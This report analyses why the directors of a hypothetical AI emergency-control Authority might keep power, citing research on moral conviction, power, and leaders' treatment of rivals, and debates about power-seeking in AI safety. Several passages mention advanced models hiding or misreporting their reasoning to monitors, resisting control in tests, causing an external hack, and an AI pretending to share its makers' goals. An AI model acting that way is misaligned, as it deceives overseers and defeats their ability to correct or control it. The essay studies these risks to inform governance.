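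By the next vote, the Authority's directors have a new reason to stay, since their successors would open the files and the scandal might discredit all AI safety rules. A dozen developers might then refuse to follow any. The directors' fear of this may be sincere and even correct. They count it as a danger of handing over, so it raises *g*, the yearly chance of a catastrophe after a handover, although they caused the danger themselves. Their estimate of *k* doesn't change, because they believe everything they did was for safety. But the true *k* has gone up, because inspectors who can't see the tests can't catch an Authority that goes wrong.

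A modest error in *k* is enough to change the decision. With the invented numbers used earlier, the Authority should hand over control if the true *k* is 0.4%. If the directors estimate *k* at half that, they expect another year in control to cause a loss of 0.25 and prevent one of 0.30, so they extend their control.

None of these steps is inevitable. The directors had a good reason for the first delay, and a rule that forces them to show a virus design to careless inspectors is bad. But they could have told the inspectors at once that they were withholding a report, and asked a court to decide whether they could. Then they would have had no secret to protect, and a later handover would not have threatened anyone.

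### When people feel sure of the right outcome

Experiments give some support to the first step, in which certainty about an end makes rules seem less important. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term *moral mandate* for a strong attitude held with moral conviction. She hypothesizes that people with a moral mandate about an outcome care much less about whether the procedure behind it was fair.

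Skitka and Houston (2001) tested this in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* with a newspaper-style account of a double murder. Each of 136 students read one of twelve versions. Depending on the version, the accused man was clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or neither. To get a search warrant, the detective either told a magistrate the truth or lied about an informer's reliability. The court then convicted or acquitted the man.

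When students knew whether the man was guilty, they judged the outcome almost entirely by whether the verdict was correct. The verdict's correctness explained 41% of the variation in their ratings, and the procedure explained 3%. The detective's lie mattered to ratings of the outcome only when guilt was unclear. On a scale from −4 to +4, those students rated the outcome an average of 1.04 after an honest investigation and −0.41 after a dishonest one, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The students had noticed the lie and rated the legal process as less fair because of it, but it didn't make a correct verdict seem unfair to them.

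In their second experiment, Skitka and Houston tested a much worse breach. 123 students read that the accused man had died, either by execution after a proper trial or because a victim's father shot him outside the courthouse. Students who knew that he was guilty did not rate the execution as significantly fairer than the shooting. Those who were unsure of his guilt did, rating the execution 0.35 and the shooting −1.29.

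A national survey found a similar pattern in the real case of Elián González, a Cuban boy rescued at sea at age five. US agents later took him by force from relatives in Miami to return him to his father. The strength of people's moral mandate about the case, measured weeks before the raid, best predicted how fair they later thought the government had been. Their earlier opinion of the government's fairness did not significantly improve the prediction.

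Napier and Tyler disputed this line of research in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008). The reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008), argued that people with strong convictions accept or reject a decision mainly according to whether they think it is morally correct. More recent experiments in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* support this view. People's moral agreement with a punished act was a better predictor of whether they would obey the authority than the authority's reputation for fair procedure. However, according to the paper, the descriptions of the act may simply have been more striking than the descriptions of the procedure.

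Most of these people were onlookers judging what others had done, and many were students. The results suggest that the Authority's staff and supporters would complain less about the missing reports if they were already sure a handover would be a disaster, but the results don't show that people in power break rules when they feel certain. The directors might be hard to persuade. According to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, strong moral convictions are surprisingly resistant to social influence, and people feel that giving up their moral beliefs would mean no longer being themselves.

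Research on *moral licensing*, the idea that doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad later, seems at first to fit the Authority even better. In the original studies, published in 2001, people who had the chance to pick a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. Similarly, directors who had prevented a catastrophe might feel entitled to bend a few rules.

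The finding has held up badly. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the original studies with 932 Americans and found almost no effect in hiring decisions about ethnicity and the opposite effect in those about gender. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) picked studies at random from the whole field and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the repeats, 8% did, 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the reverse, with one good deed leading to another.

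*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), which combines 115 experiments on 21,770 people, suggests why some attempts to replicate moral licensing failed. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found a medium-sized effect when participants were being watched and none when they weren't. Many of the failed replications took place online, where nobody was watching. If this is right, a good record mainly changes what people think others will let them get away with, so public gratitude might do more to loosen the rules on the Authority than its directors' private sense of virtue. But one analysis isn't enough to settle the doubts about the theory, and noble-cause corruption doesn't depend on licensing. An officer who lies in court to jail a violent man thinks the lie itself is good, so he doesn't need an earlier good deed to excuse it.

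### Yudkowsky's rule against taking power for the common good

People who fall into noble-cause corruption feel that they are acting well, so telling them to examine their consciences does little good. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a rule instead, "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He suggests that evolution gave people a sincere belief that they seek power for everyone's benefit, because ancestors who acted on that belief gained power and had more children. He therefore calls human brains "corrupted hardware", and a person's sense that taking power would be best for the group is weak evidence that it would be.

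Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence from the directors' vote can be. Suppose there is an even chance that another extension is right. The directors would vote to extend 95% of the time if it were right and, because of their bias, 80% of the time if it were wrong. Their vote to extend then raises the chance that extending is right from 50% to only about 54%. If an impartial panel also voted to extend 95% of the time when it was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong, its vote would raise the chance to about 83%. A vote by the biased directors to hand over control would be much stronger evidence than their vote to extend. It would put the chance that handing over is right at 80%, because they would vote that way only 5% of the time if extending were right.

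Yudkowsky still thinks that consequences are what ultimately matter. He thinks people should follow the rule because ignoring it has led to terrible results, and that a species with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. He also exempts a well-designed AI because he thinks it would have no inborn tendency to be corrupted by power. The directors might take this as a reason to ask an AI whether they should stay in power. But the Authority would have trained that AI, and its directors would decide whether to believe the answer.

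The evolutionary story is the weakest part of the argument, because Yudkowsky offers little evidence for it. Critics of a single dominant AI project have illustrated another explanation of why power corrupts with the One Ring from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The wisest characters in the book refuse the Ring because they fear what it would do to them, even if they meant to use it for good. Unlike the Ring, AI is not evil in itself. But people behave well partly because they need other people's cooperation and approval, and the directors of a project powerful enough to rule the world would need neither. Such a project would also attract people who want power. On this account, the directors could start out with sound judgment and lose it only because nobody could push back.

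The rule also doesn't quite fit the Authority. It forbids cheating to seize power, but the Authority received its power lawfully and extends it by a lawful vote. If the rule covered every decision to keep power, it would forbid even the first extension, which was probably right. Yudkowsky's argument better supports having someone other than the directors decide whether to extend the Authority's power.

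### When breaking the rules is right

The philosopher Michael Walzer agreed that leaders should sometimes break even the most serious moral rules. In a 1973 essay on the problem of *dirty hands*, he imagined a newly elected leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the rebel probably knows where bombs are about to go off. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order but would still have done something seriously wrong. He and Klockars agreed that a good leader would know this, feel guilty, and ideally face some penalty. The directors who hid their reports felt no guilt, because they had persuaded themselves that a security hold broke no rule worth keeping.

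Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a country may override the ban on attacking civilians only in a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. He thought Britain might have met this test when it stood alone against Germany and could strike back only by bombing German cities. But Britain did most of the bombing later, after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, when a German victory was no longer close and the emergency that might have excused the bombing had passed.

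An existential catastrophe from AI is clearly bad enough to meet the second condition. Imminence is harder to establish, because the acute risk period could last for decades. If directors call a danger imminent whenever it could arrive within the year, they can call it imminent every year of that period.

They could reply that Walzer's test comes too late for AI. Britain had months to see an invasion coming, but a model able to overpower humanity might come without warning, so someone has to be in control before the danger is imminent. This is a good reason to have an Authority, and possibly to keep it for a long time, but not to let it break its own rules. By Walzer's standard, each breach would need an imminent danger of its own. Holding back the virus report for a few days while the inspectors arranged a secure room might meet that standard, but holding back nine reports for a year would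 not.

### The same suspicion among people who work on AI

People in the field have begun to accuse one another of something like noble-cause corruption. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research and model weights from the public. The argument did not imply that anyone was selfish, or even that these choices were wrong. But outsiders cannot easily check motives, and they tend to resist anyone who is gathering power.

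The most useful part of the argument concerns people who think their job is to *ensure* that AI goes well, which is by definition the job of the Authority's directors. People with that aim have to worry about everyone who might spoil the plan, so they are tempted to control them. When those others resist, the plan looks less secure and the temptation grows.

Critics replied that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group. Others doubted the comparison with other movements, since environmental campaigners also want to reorganize whole economies and say that time is short. People disagreed more sharply about plans to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building one. Some thought such a plan came close to taking over the world, whatever its purpose. Others answered that it matters who would end up in charge, because a researcher who urges a government to act gains almost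 no power if the government agrees. That seems right about the researcher, but the same concern then applies to the government.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar criticism in a podcast interview in August 2026. He worried that AI might escape human control and that a few companies or people might end up controlling it, and he thought fear of the first could bring about the second. He said some people are so nervous about the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would give up a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* also reported that Amodei was the likely target. Amodei had warned in June that Anthropic's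 Mythos model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, and he is one of the industry's leading advocates of government regulation.

Altman makes essentially the point that the Authority illustrates, but he competes with Amodei and would benefit if people saw Anthropic's caution as a bid for control. OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed, as SiliconANGLE observed. It has, however, released two open-weight models, while Anthropic has released none. The kind of regulation Amodei wants would also bind Anthropic, which makes it an odd way to seize power, though strict rules can help large companies by keeping smaller ones out.

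Altman also appeals to a noble cause when he says that people should "deeply control the future", and someone who sincerely believes that could use it to excuse a good deal. Almost everyone in this dispute claims to be protecting the public, so their stated motives are little evidence of which of them would be dangerous with emergency control. Their willingness to let outsiders inspect their work when the results are embarrassing would be better evidence.

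## Why holders come to think that nobody else can do the job

Even if the Authority's directors opened every file to inspectors, they could still misjudge how good they are at their work. An *indispensability belief* is a holder's belief that no available successor could do the job safely. This is a judgment about competence, so directors who have it may think their likely successors are decent people but still expect them to fail.

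Noble-cause corruption mostly hides *k*, the chance of permanent misrule. Directors' belief that they are indispensable distorts the other two probabilities in the handover comparison. Directors who overrate themselves underestimate *h*, the danger under their own control, and if they also underrate their successors, they overestimate *g*, the danger after a handover.

Small errors in the directors' estimates are enough to keep them in control. With the earlier invented numbers and a *k* of 0.4%, a handover is the better choice. But if the directors put *h* at 0.1% instead of 0.2%, and *g* at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, they will expect another year in control to prevent a loss of 0.50 and cause a loss of 0.45, so they will stay.

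A clean record does little to correct them. Suppose the Authority has gone ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of that is 98% if *h* is 0.2% a year, but still 60% if *h* is 5%. Ten good years therefore favor the lower figure by less than two to one, although they probably feel like proof to the people who lived through them. The successors have no record because nobody has let them do the job.

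The belief that nobody else can do the job can also be true. In the Authority's first year, its staff might be the only people who have handled a model that deceives its testers, and passing such a model to beginners could be disastrous. So it matters how the directors came to hold this belief.

### What power does to confidence

Psychologists have tested whether feeling powerful makes people overrate what they can do. In one experiment, Nathanael Fast and colleagues let people choose whether to roll a die themselves or have someone else roll it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the low-power group, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008). Fast took this as evidence of *illusory control*, a sense of control over outcomes that depend entirely on chance.

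People might also roll a die because they enjoy it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing a lottery ticket rarely makes people feel likelier to win, contrary to what psychologists had long believed. In one experiment, people who picked three numbers from one to six rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, while people who received three numbers at random rated theirs at 5.45. When choosers did feel luckier, it was because some of them already believed that certain options were better. Klusowski and colleagues did not study power, so their findings don't refute Fast's result, but they make it harder to infer that someone who wants to roll the die thinks it will help.

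Overconfidence is closer to the directors' problem. Fast and colleagues (2012), in *Power and overconfident decision making*, reported five experiments. Three had people recall an experience of power, one measured how much power people had at work, and one gave them high-power or low-power roles. Power led to overconfident decisions that lost people money. The link disappeared when people's power was not on their minds, or when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they had power. If that holds outside the laboratory, directors who regularly hear about their own failures should judge themselves more accurately.

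Some other findings in this field have failed to replicate. One pair of experiments suggested that feeling powerful made people better at golf and darts, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack et al., 2015) found little or no effect. *Bullseye!*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, puts the difference at 0.09 standard deviations among 603 people. Another entry, *From Power to Inaction*, records a second power study that failed to replicate. Neither study was about overconfidence, but much of the research relies on the same exercise, in which participants recall a time when they had power. Online workers widely dislike that exercise, according to *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019), and people who resent a task may not do it properly. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a survey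 of the literature, adds that studies generally use small samples and change participants' power only slightly.

Real power may also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2025) combined 154 papers in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* and found that how powerful people feel explains their behavior better than how much power they have. Feeling powerful made people bolder, but actual power also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited. Some directors might become more cautious once they see what a mistake could do. The experiments are a reason to check the directors' confidence against something other than their own judgment, but they can't show that any particular director is overconfident.

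### What subordinates tell the people in charge

One such check is advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the fourth study, they were also less accurate. This evidence is somewhat stronger than the die-rolling evidence because it includes data from real workplaces as well as experiments.

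Warnings can also get lost before they reach the directors. If warnings from the Authority's testers have to go through four levels of management, and each level passes on 70% of those it receives, only 24% reach the directors. This can happen without anyone lying, because each manager drops the warnings that seem minor or might annoy the boss. The directors then conclude that the Authority is running well, while they read in the newspapers about a rival laboratory's mistakes.

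Political leaders similarly struggle to find out what people think of them. In 2015, when Rwanda was deciding whether President Paul Kagame could run again, a Kenyan newspaper reported that lawmakers had found only ten Rwandans who opposed it. In the referendum that followed, 1.1% of voters said no, which was probably tens of thousands of people in a country with about six million voters. Scholars still disagree about whether Vladimir Putin's high approval ratings are real or whether Russians lie to pollsters. A leader who punishes critics has the same trouble telling which praise is sincere.

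The Authority could get flattering reports without punishing anyone. Its engineers could not do the same work anywhere else if they lost their jobs, so they would have good reason to keep quiet about a director's mistake.

### How secrecy can make the belief true

The Authority would have to keep some things secret, such as the weights of its models and anything that explains how to make a dangerous virus. But people learn to manage dangerous AI by working with it, and secrecy limits how many people can do that.

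In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, expects the first project to build AGI to keep it secret by default for some months, out of fear of a public backlash and of competitors racing to catch up. A few dozen people would have to make sure the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak. The president would probably know about the project but lack the technical knowledge to judge its safety.

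Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that people will have a superhuman AI that they wrongly believe shares its makers' goals. They would want to believe this because otherwise they would have to admit to taking an enormous risk. The AI might also be pretending to share them. In this report's terms, *h* would be very high, but the holder would think it was low.

Secrecy also affects *g*, and here the holder's estimate can be correct. Suppose *h* stays at 0.2% and *k* is now 0.2%, so each year of control brings an expected loss of 0.25. If the Authority's directors keep all experience inside the Authority, *g* rises by 0.05 percentage points a year as everyone else falls behind, whereas if they train successors, it falls by the same amount.

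| Years in control | *g* if experience stays inside | Better choice | *g* if successors get training | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | Extend | 0.5% | Extend |
| 2 | 0.6% | Extend | 0.4% | Hand over |
| 4 | 0.7% | Extend | 0.3% | Hand over |

The first extension is right whether or not the directors keep everything inside the Authority. If they do, each later extension is also right at the time of the vote, by a wider margin each time. An honest auditor who arrived in the fourth year would agree that nobody else was ready. To see that the Authority's own secrecy was the cause, the auditor would have to examine what it had done since its first year.

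Kokotajlo used to think that openness would harm humanity by setting off a race that someone careless or aggressive would win, and that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to develop it first. He has changed his mind about both. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that secrecy would keep information from the American public but not from the Chinese government. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress while Soviet spies reported on it to Stalin. He also expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power. For example, they might fear that giving it up would put them on trial for earlier reckless decisions, and ask their AI how to avoid that.

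His alternative keeps little secret except the weights. A company would publish what its best internal models can do and its argument that they are safe. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, and let its own staff criticize the safety argument in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. Some bad actors would also learn things sooner, which he accepts, but he thinks project leaders will exaggerate this problem.

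Kokotajlo says he is not confident in any of this. One reader of the essay raised a serious problem in reply: whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power, however many people are watching, and a government that learned what was at stake might take over the project. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. His plan would not force the Authority to hand over control, but thousands of outsiders would have worked with its models, so the directors could no longer say that nobody else knew how to do the job.

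### Presidents who say they are still needed

Political leaders offer some evidence of how often people try to stay when a fixed mandate ends. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to end in or after 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to remain in office, as did about half of those outside the world's strongest democracies. Roughly two-thirds of the 60 attempts succeeded.

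In 40 of the 60 attempts, these leaders mainly tried to amend the constitution. Others asked the courts to reinterpret it, or adopted a new one and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted. None simply ignored it, and most of these moves were formally lawful, like the Authority's extensions.

Leaders often said they were staying because the country needed them. After the vote that let him run again, Kagame told Rwandans, "You requested me to lead the country again after 2017", and added that he didn't think the country needed an eternal leader. The amendment could keep him in office until 2034. In Angola, President José Eduardo dos Santos reached the end of his term in 2002, the year a long civil war formally ended, but he did not face an election until 2012. Officials repeatedly postponed it, always saying the country needed more time to prepare.

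These explanations show what leaders expected people to accept, but not whether the leaders believed them. Some surely just wanted power, and the Authority's directors are supposed to be unlike them. The comparison is still useful because presidents can make their successors look weak, much as the Authority can. As Versteeg and colleagues explain, a president who stays long enough can fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees, and becomes so well known that challengers have little chance of winning.

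Some leaders go further and pick a weak successor. In 2002, Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, passed over senior members of his party for the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". The senior members defected and the party lost the election. Directors who insist on a successor who would do everything their way may be tempted to make the same choice, and can then cite that successor's inexperience as a reason to stay longer.

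Most leaders who reached the end of their term did not try to stay, so it is quite possible for a holder to leave. A request for more time is not always suspect, either. In South Korea, people widely agree that a single five-year term is too short to govern effectively, and there have been many proposals to change it, none of which would let the sitting president serve longer. The Authority's directors could likewise argue for a longer mandate and offer to let other people serve it.

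### Does feeling responsible make it easier to leave?

Power can make people more generous. *As power grows, so does generosity* (Kosdrosky, 2015) describes experiments in which Leigh Tost and colleagues had people divide money and other resources between themselves and others. The researchers varied how powerful the participants felt. When participants knew that their decisions would affect other people in the future, those who felt more powerful gave more. Tost's explanation was that they felt responsible for people who would depend on them.

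The wider research on power and generosity is less clear. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helping others. The effect depended on whether other people could see the behavior and on the kind of appeal people were responding to. This fits Tost's result, which also appeared only under particular conditions.

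The directors would think about future generations constantly, so Tost's result may well apply to them. If so, they would be more willing to give up money, comfort or prestige. If they came to believe that a handover was best for the people who depend on them, a strong sense of responsibility would help them accept what they would personally lose by leaving.

But generosity in the experiments meant giving people resources, whereas a handover means letting other people make the decisions, including bad ones. Directors who think their successors will fail will feel that leaving means abandoning everyone who relies on them, and the more responsible they feel, the harder it will be to go. Their sense of responsibility therefore makes them more likely to act on their judgment of their successors' competence, but can't correct that judgment. It might do more good if they saw their duty as preparing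 future people to manage AI as well as protecting them from it.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

A version of this argument is now going on inside the leading AI companies, although they do not have emergency control. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees are discussing whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Others think the companies should stop training new ones.

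There are good reasons not to release such models. They have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to the people monitoring them. If their makers cannot control them, millions of customers will not be able to either. Not releasing a model also keeps criminals from using it, as long as nobody steals it.

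Withholding a model from release does much less to prevent loss of control. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company that calls a model too dangerous for anyone else gives a reason to raise *g*, but much of the same danger belongs in *h*.

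Under one proposal, AI companies would give outsiders products for business, science and mathematics built on the models they withhold. Outsiders would learn to use what the models produce but get little practice in controlling the models themselves. After a few years, the companies could truthfully say that nobody else had the experience to take over.

Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. That fits the finding that powerful people take less advice, though it is only the impression of unnamed employees, and executives may know things their staff do not. Both companies say they are prepared to go slower. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had put off part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

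### What is the holder doing to make itself replaceable?

Directors who think nobody else can do their job should be alarmed, because illness, a scandal or an attack could remove them at any time. If they mean what they say, they should be working hard to make themselves replaceable. Their efforts to do so are therefore a better test of the belief than how strongly they hold it, and outsiders can apply this test without deciding whether the belief is correct.

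The Authority could start by letting people from two possible successor bodies work with its strongest models at a secure site, with full access to its records of accidents and near misses. Once a year, these people could judge whether a new model was safe before seeing the Authority's verdict. Later they could run the site for a month while the Authority's staff watched and stepped in only to prevent an accident. The directors would then have some evidence about *g* beyond what they had imagined.

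Training successors would teach more people dangerous things, and one of them might be a spy. It would also take experienced staff away from safety work, which could raise *h* for a while. These drawbacks might justify starting with twenty trainees instead of two thousand, but they hardly justify starting with none. Someone other than the directors should choose the trainees, because the directors might choose people they could guide, as Moi did.

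If the trainees did badly, for example by approving a model that the Authority's testers knew was hiding something, the directors would have a strong case for keeping control for another year. They could tell the public what the trainees had missed and how they planned to teach it. Directors who had trained nobody might also be right that a handover was too dangerous, but they would have no plan for making it safer by the next vote.

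## Why holders see rivals as dangers

Directors who think their successors would fail can train them. Training doesn't help if the directors think the successors mean harm, because more skill would make them more dangerous. Doubts about other people's motives therefore raise a holder's estimate of *g*, the yearly chance of a catastrophe after a handover, in a way that is hard to correct.

A fairly small change in suspicion can decide the Authority's vote. Suppose *g* is 0.4% if the successor is well-intentioned and 1.4% if it secretly wants to dominate everyone else. Directors who see a 10% chance of bad intentions will put *g* at 0.5%. With a *k* of 0.4% and the other invented numbers unchanged, they should hand over control. If they see a 30% chance, *g* rises to 0.7% and they should keep it. The two choices tie at 25%, and the directors' suspicion could pass that level without their learning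 anything new about AI.

### How insecure leaders treat talented people

Psychologists have studied a simple version of this suspicion, in which a leader decides what to do with a talented group member. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments, and *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how they worked.

Participants answered questions that measured their *dominance motivation*, the desire for authority over others, and their *prestige motivation*, the desire for respect and admiration. The researchers then made some participants leaders, who could direct the group, evaluate its members and decide their rewards. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. For comparison, other participants were in groups where everyone had equal authority.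 Finally, the experimenter mentioned in passing that one member of the group was especially good at the task.

Maner and Mead found that most leaders did what was best for the group, except those who were high in dominance motivation and could lose their position. In a puzzle task, these leaders made a talented member the timekeeper instead of letting them direct the work or build the puzzle. When they had to exclude someone, they excluded the talented member and kept an inept one. Given clues that would help the group, they kept most of the best ones to themselves. Leaders with the same motivation did none of this when their position was secure. Leaders high in prestige motivation gave the talented member an influential role even when they could lose their own.

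Some leaders keep a rival close instead of excluding them. Mead and Maner, in *On keeping your enemies close*, reported three experiments in which dominance-motivated leaders stayed near people who threatened their power. In one, participants arranged chairs for themselves and a talented person at a workstation. Those with an insecure position placed the chairs about 5 inches apart, while those in the equal-authority group placed them about 25 inches apart. The more threatened they felt, the closer they sat. In another, they chose to share a room with the talented person even though the researchers had said that working separately would produce better results.

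Case and Maner ran four experiments in 2014 on whether leaders would keep talented people apart from the group. Insecure, dominance-motivated leaders limited the messages a talented person could exchange with others, or put that person in a room alone. They chose a way of working that left no time for personal conversation, and they paired the talented person with someone whose personality was supposed to clash. They let less skilled members talk freely.

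A director of the Authority could, in the name of security, bar a national laboratory from the Authority's meetings, station Authority staff in the laboratory's offices, and forbid two possible successors to share their research. Each measure could have a good reason, but together they would leave no successor strong enough to take over.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers told leaders that their group was competing against another one. Dominance-motivated leaders then gave the talented person a real role and saw them as less of a threat. Everyone in the acute risk period faces the same danger from AI, so directors might trust their successors more if they saw them as allies against it, but they might instead see them as the competing group. The experiments measured only how leaders treated their own members, so an outside rival might unite the Authority's staff and make a handover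 to that rival harder.

*How Power Corrupts Relationships* (Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky, 2012) reports a related pattern: people with more power were more likely to think that someone had done them a favor for selfish reasons, which made them less grateful and less trusting. Some of this cynicism may be accurate, because people do flatter anyone who controls something they want. But it means a possible successor can arouse suspicion whatever it does. The Authority's directors might call a laboratory secretive for keeping its safety data, yet see a bid for access to their models if it gave them the data for free.

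### What a puzzle task can show about real power

The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a government or an AI company. The leaders had power for a single session, over people they would probably never meet again, and had little to lose. Maner and Case report the direction of the results but, except for the distance between the chairs, seldom their size. The effects also depend on a personality trait and an assigned situation together, which takes far more participants to measure reliably than a simple difference between two groups. The pattern recurs across several papers, which is reassuring, but overlapping teams designed all of them. Successful replications by researchers with no stake in the theory would be stronger evidence.

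The experiments also made the talented person harmless. Including that person always helped the group, so any leader who refused was putting rank first. A real successor to the Authority might be both talented and dangerous. The experiments can show that some leaders push useful people aside to protect their position, but they can't show how often a real leader's suspicions are mistaken.

It is also unclear how many of the Authority's directors would behave this way, because they don't want to rule. But they might still score fairly high on dominance motivation. Many conscientious administrators would agree with the questionnaire statement "I enjoy planning things and deciding what other people should do". Dominance motivation also correlates with wanting to earn respect, at between about 0.30 and 0.65, so an Authority that hired people who cared about earning respect would also get some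 who liked being in charge.

Even leaders who mainly want respect may become cautious when they could lose their position. In experiments that Maner and other colleagues published in 2007, participants earned $5 and could bet some of it on how well they would do in a later task. Leaders low in both motives bet more than people in the equal-authority group, while leaders high in both bet less. A second experiment, which used a different test of risk-taking, found the same caution only among leaders whose position was insecure. Betting a few dollars is very different from deciding who controls advanced AI. But if the result carries over, directors facing a vote would prefer whatever felt like the status quo, which for them is another year of control.

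Real leaders have behaved in some ways like the people in the experiments. The presidents who filled courts with loyal appointees or chose a weak successor also kept capable people from becoming strong enough to replace them. But their motives were probably more mixed than those of a student who picks a timekeeper, and they had real enemies. The experiments are therefore better for judging when to distrust a holder's suspicions than for estimating how wrong those suspicions will be.

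### Why suspicion may peak just before a handover

The warning applies mainly when a handover is approaching, because that makes a holder's power insecure. Maner and Case found that leaders behaved selfishly when they could lose their power, not when they were sure of keeping it, and they contrast this with the saying that absolute power corrupts. For most of the year, the Authority's directors can work calmly with the laboratories that might replace them. In the last two months, those laboratories have a plan for taking over, a list of files they want to see and opinions about which directors should go. The directors may then start to see the laboratories as sinister, although the laboratories themselves have not changed.

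This is also when the two sides most need to trust each other. A staged handover requires the Authority to share its accident records, security arrangements and eventually its models. If the directors withhold records of the worst accidents because they distrust the new team, that team will start without the information it most needs, and *g* really will go up.

These experiments don't justify giving the directors permanent power to make them feel secure. Leaders with a secure position treated talented people well in the laboratory, but the experiment would soon end anyway, and nobody could count on that with the Authority. A fixed departure date that the directors cannot postpone might work better, though none of these experiments tested one. The insecure leaders in the experiments could hope to keep their position by sidelining a rival, but directors who must leave whatever happens gain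 nothing by discrediting their successors.

Suspicion can also produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose the directors distrust a university laboratory and cancel its access to the Authority's models. The laboratory can no longer tell whether those models are safe, or whether the Authority will ever hand over control. It quietly keeps more chips than the rules allow and hires two engineers who have left the Authority. When inspectors find the chips, the directors feel that their distrust was justified.

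The discovery is much weaker evidence of bad intentions than the directors think. Suppose they had put the chance that the laboratory was ill-intentioned at 10%, and that an ill-intentioned laboratory would hide chips 90% of the time. If only 10% of well-intentioned laboratories would do the same, finding the chips raises the chance of bad intentions to 50%, far above the 25% at which the directors should stay in control. The directors reach 50% because they forget that they had cut the laboratory off. A well-intentioned laboratory that has just lost its access might hide chips 60% of the time, in which case the chance rises only to about 14% and the directors should still hand over.

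Scholars of international relations call a similar problem between countries a *security dilemma*. One country arms to protect itself, its neighbor sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. The danger the Authority sees can become real even if it began as a misunderstanding. Hidden chips are dangerous whatever the laboratory intended, and after several years shut out, its staff may have become hostile.

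Fear of prosecution makes this worse. Kokotajlo thought it might tempt even good leaders to keep power. The directors who withheld nine safety reports would have reason to fear a trial, so a candidate who promises to open the files threatens them personally. They can hardly give that as their reason for staying, even to themselves, so they look for a more acceptable one. They may sincerely conclude that the candidate cares more about scandal than safety, or that a year of hearings would drive away the only people who understand the models.

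Leaders who want respect may also be prone to seeing rivals as dangers. In the experiments, they could help a talented person without damaging their own reputation, but the directors would have to give their successors evidence that might ruin the directors' own reputations.

A director's prison sentence is not an existential catastrophe, so it should not count in the handover comparison. Fear of prison can still raise *g*, because staff might destroy records or refuse to explain them. Promising not to prosecute honest mistakes that directors disclose before they leave would reduce that danger, but if everything were forgiven, future directors would learn that they could break the rules without being punished.

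### The quarrel over control at OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about whether to believe a colleague who wanted initial control and said it would soon end. None of them had emergency control, but they thought they might one day build AGI, and much of their correspondence is now public.

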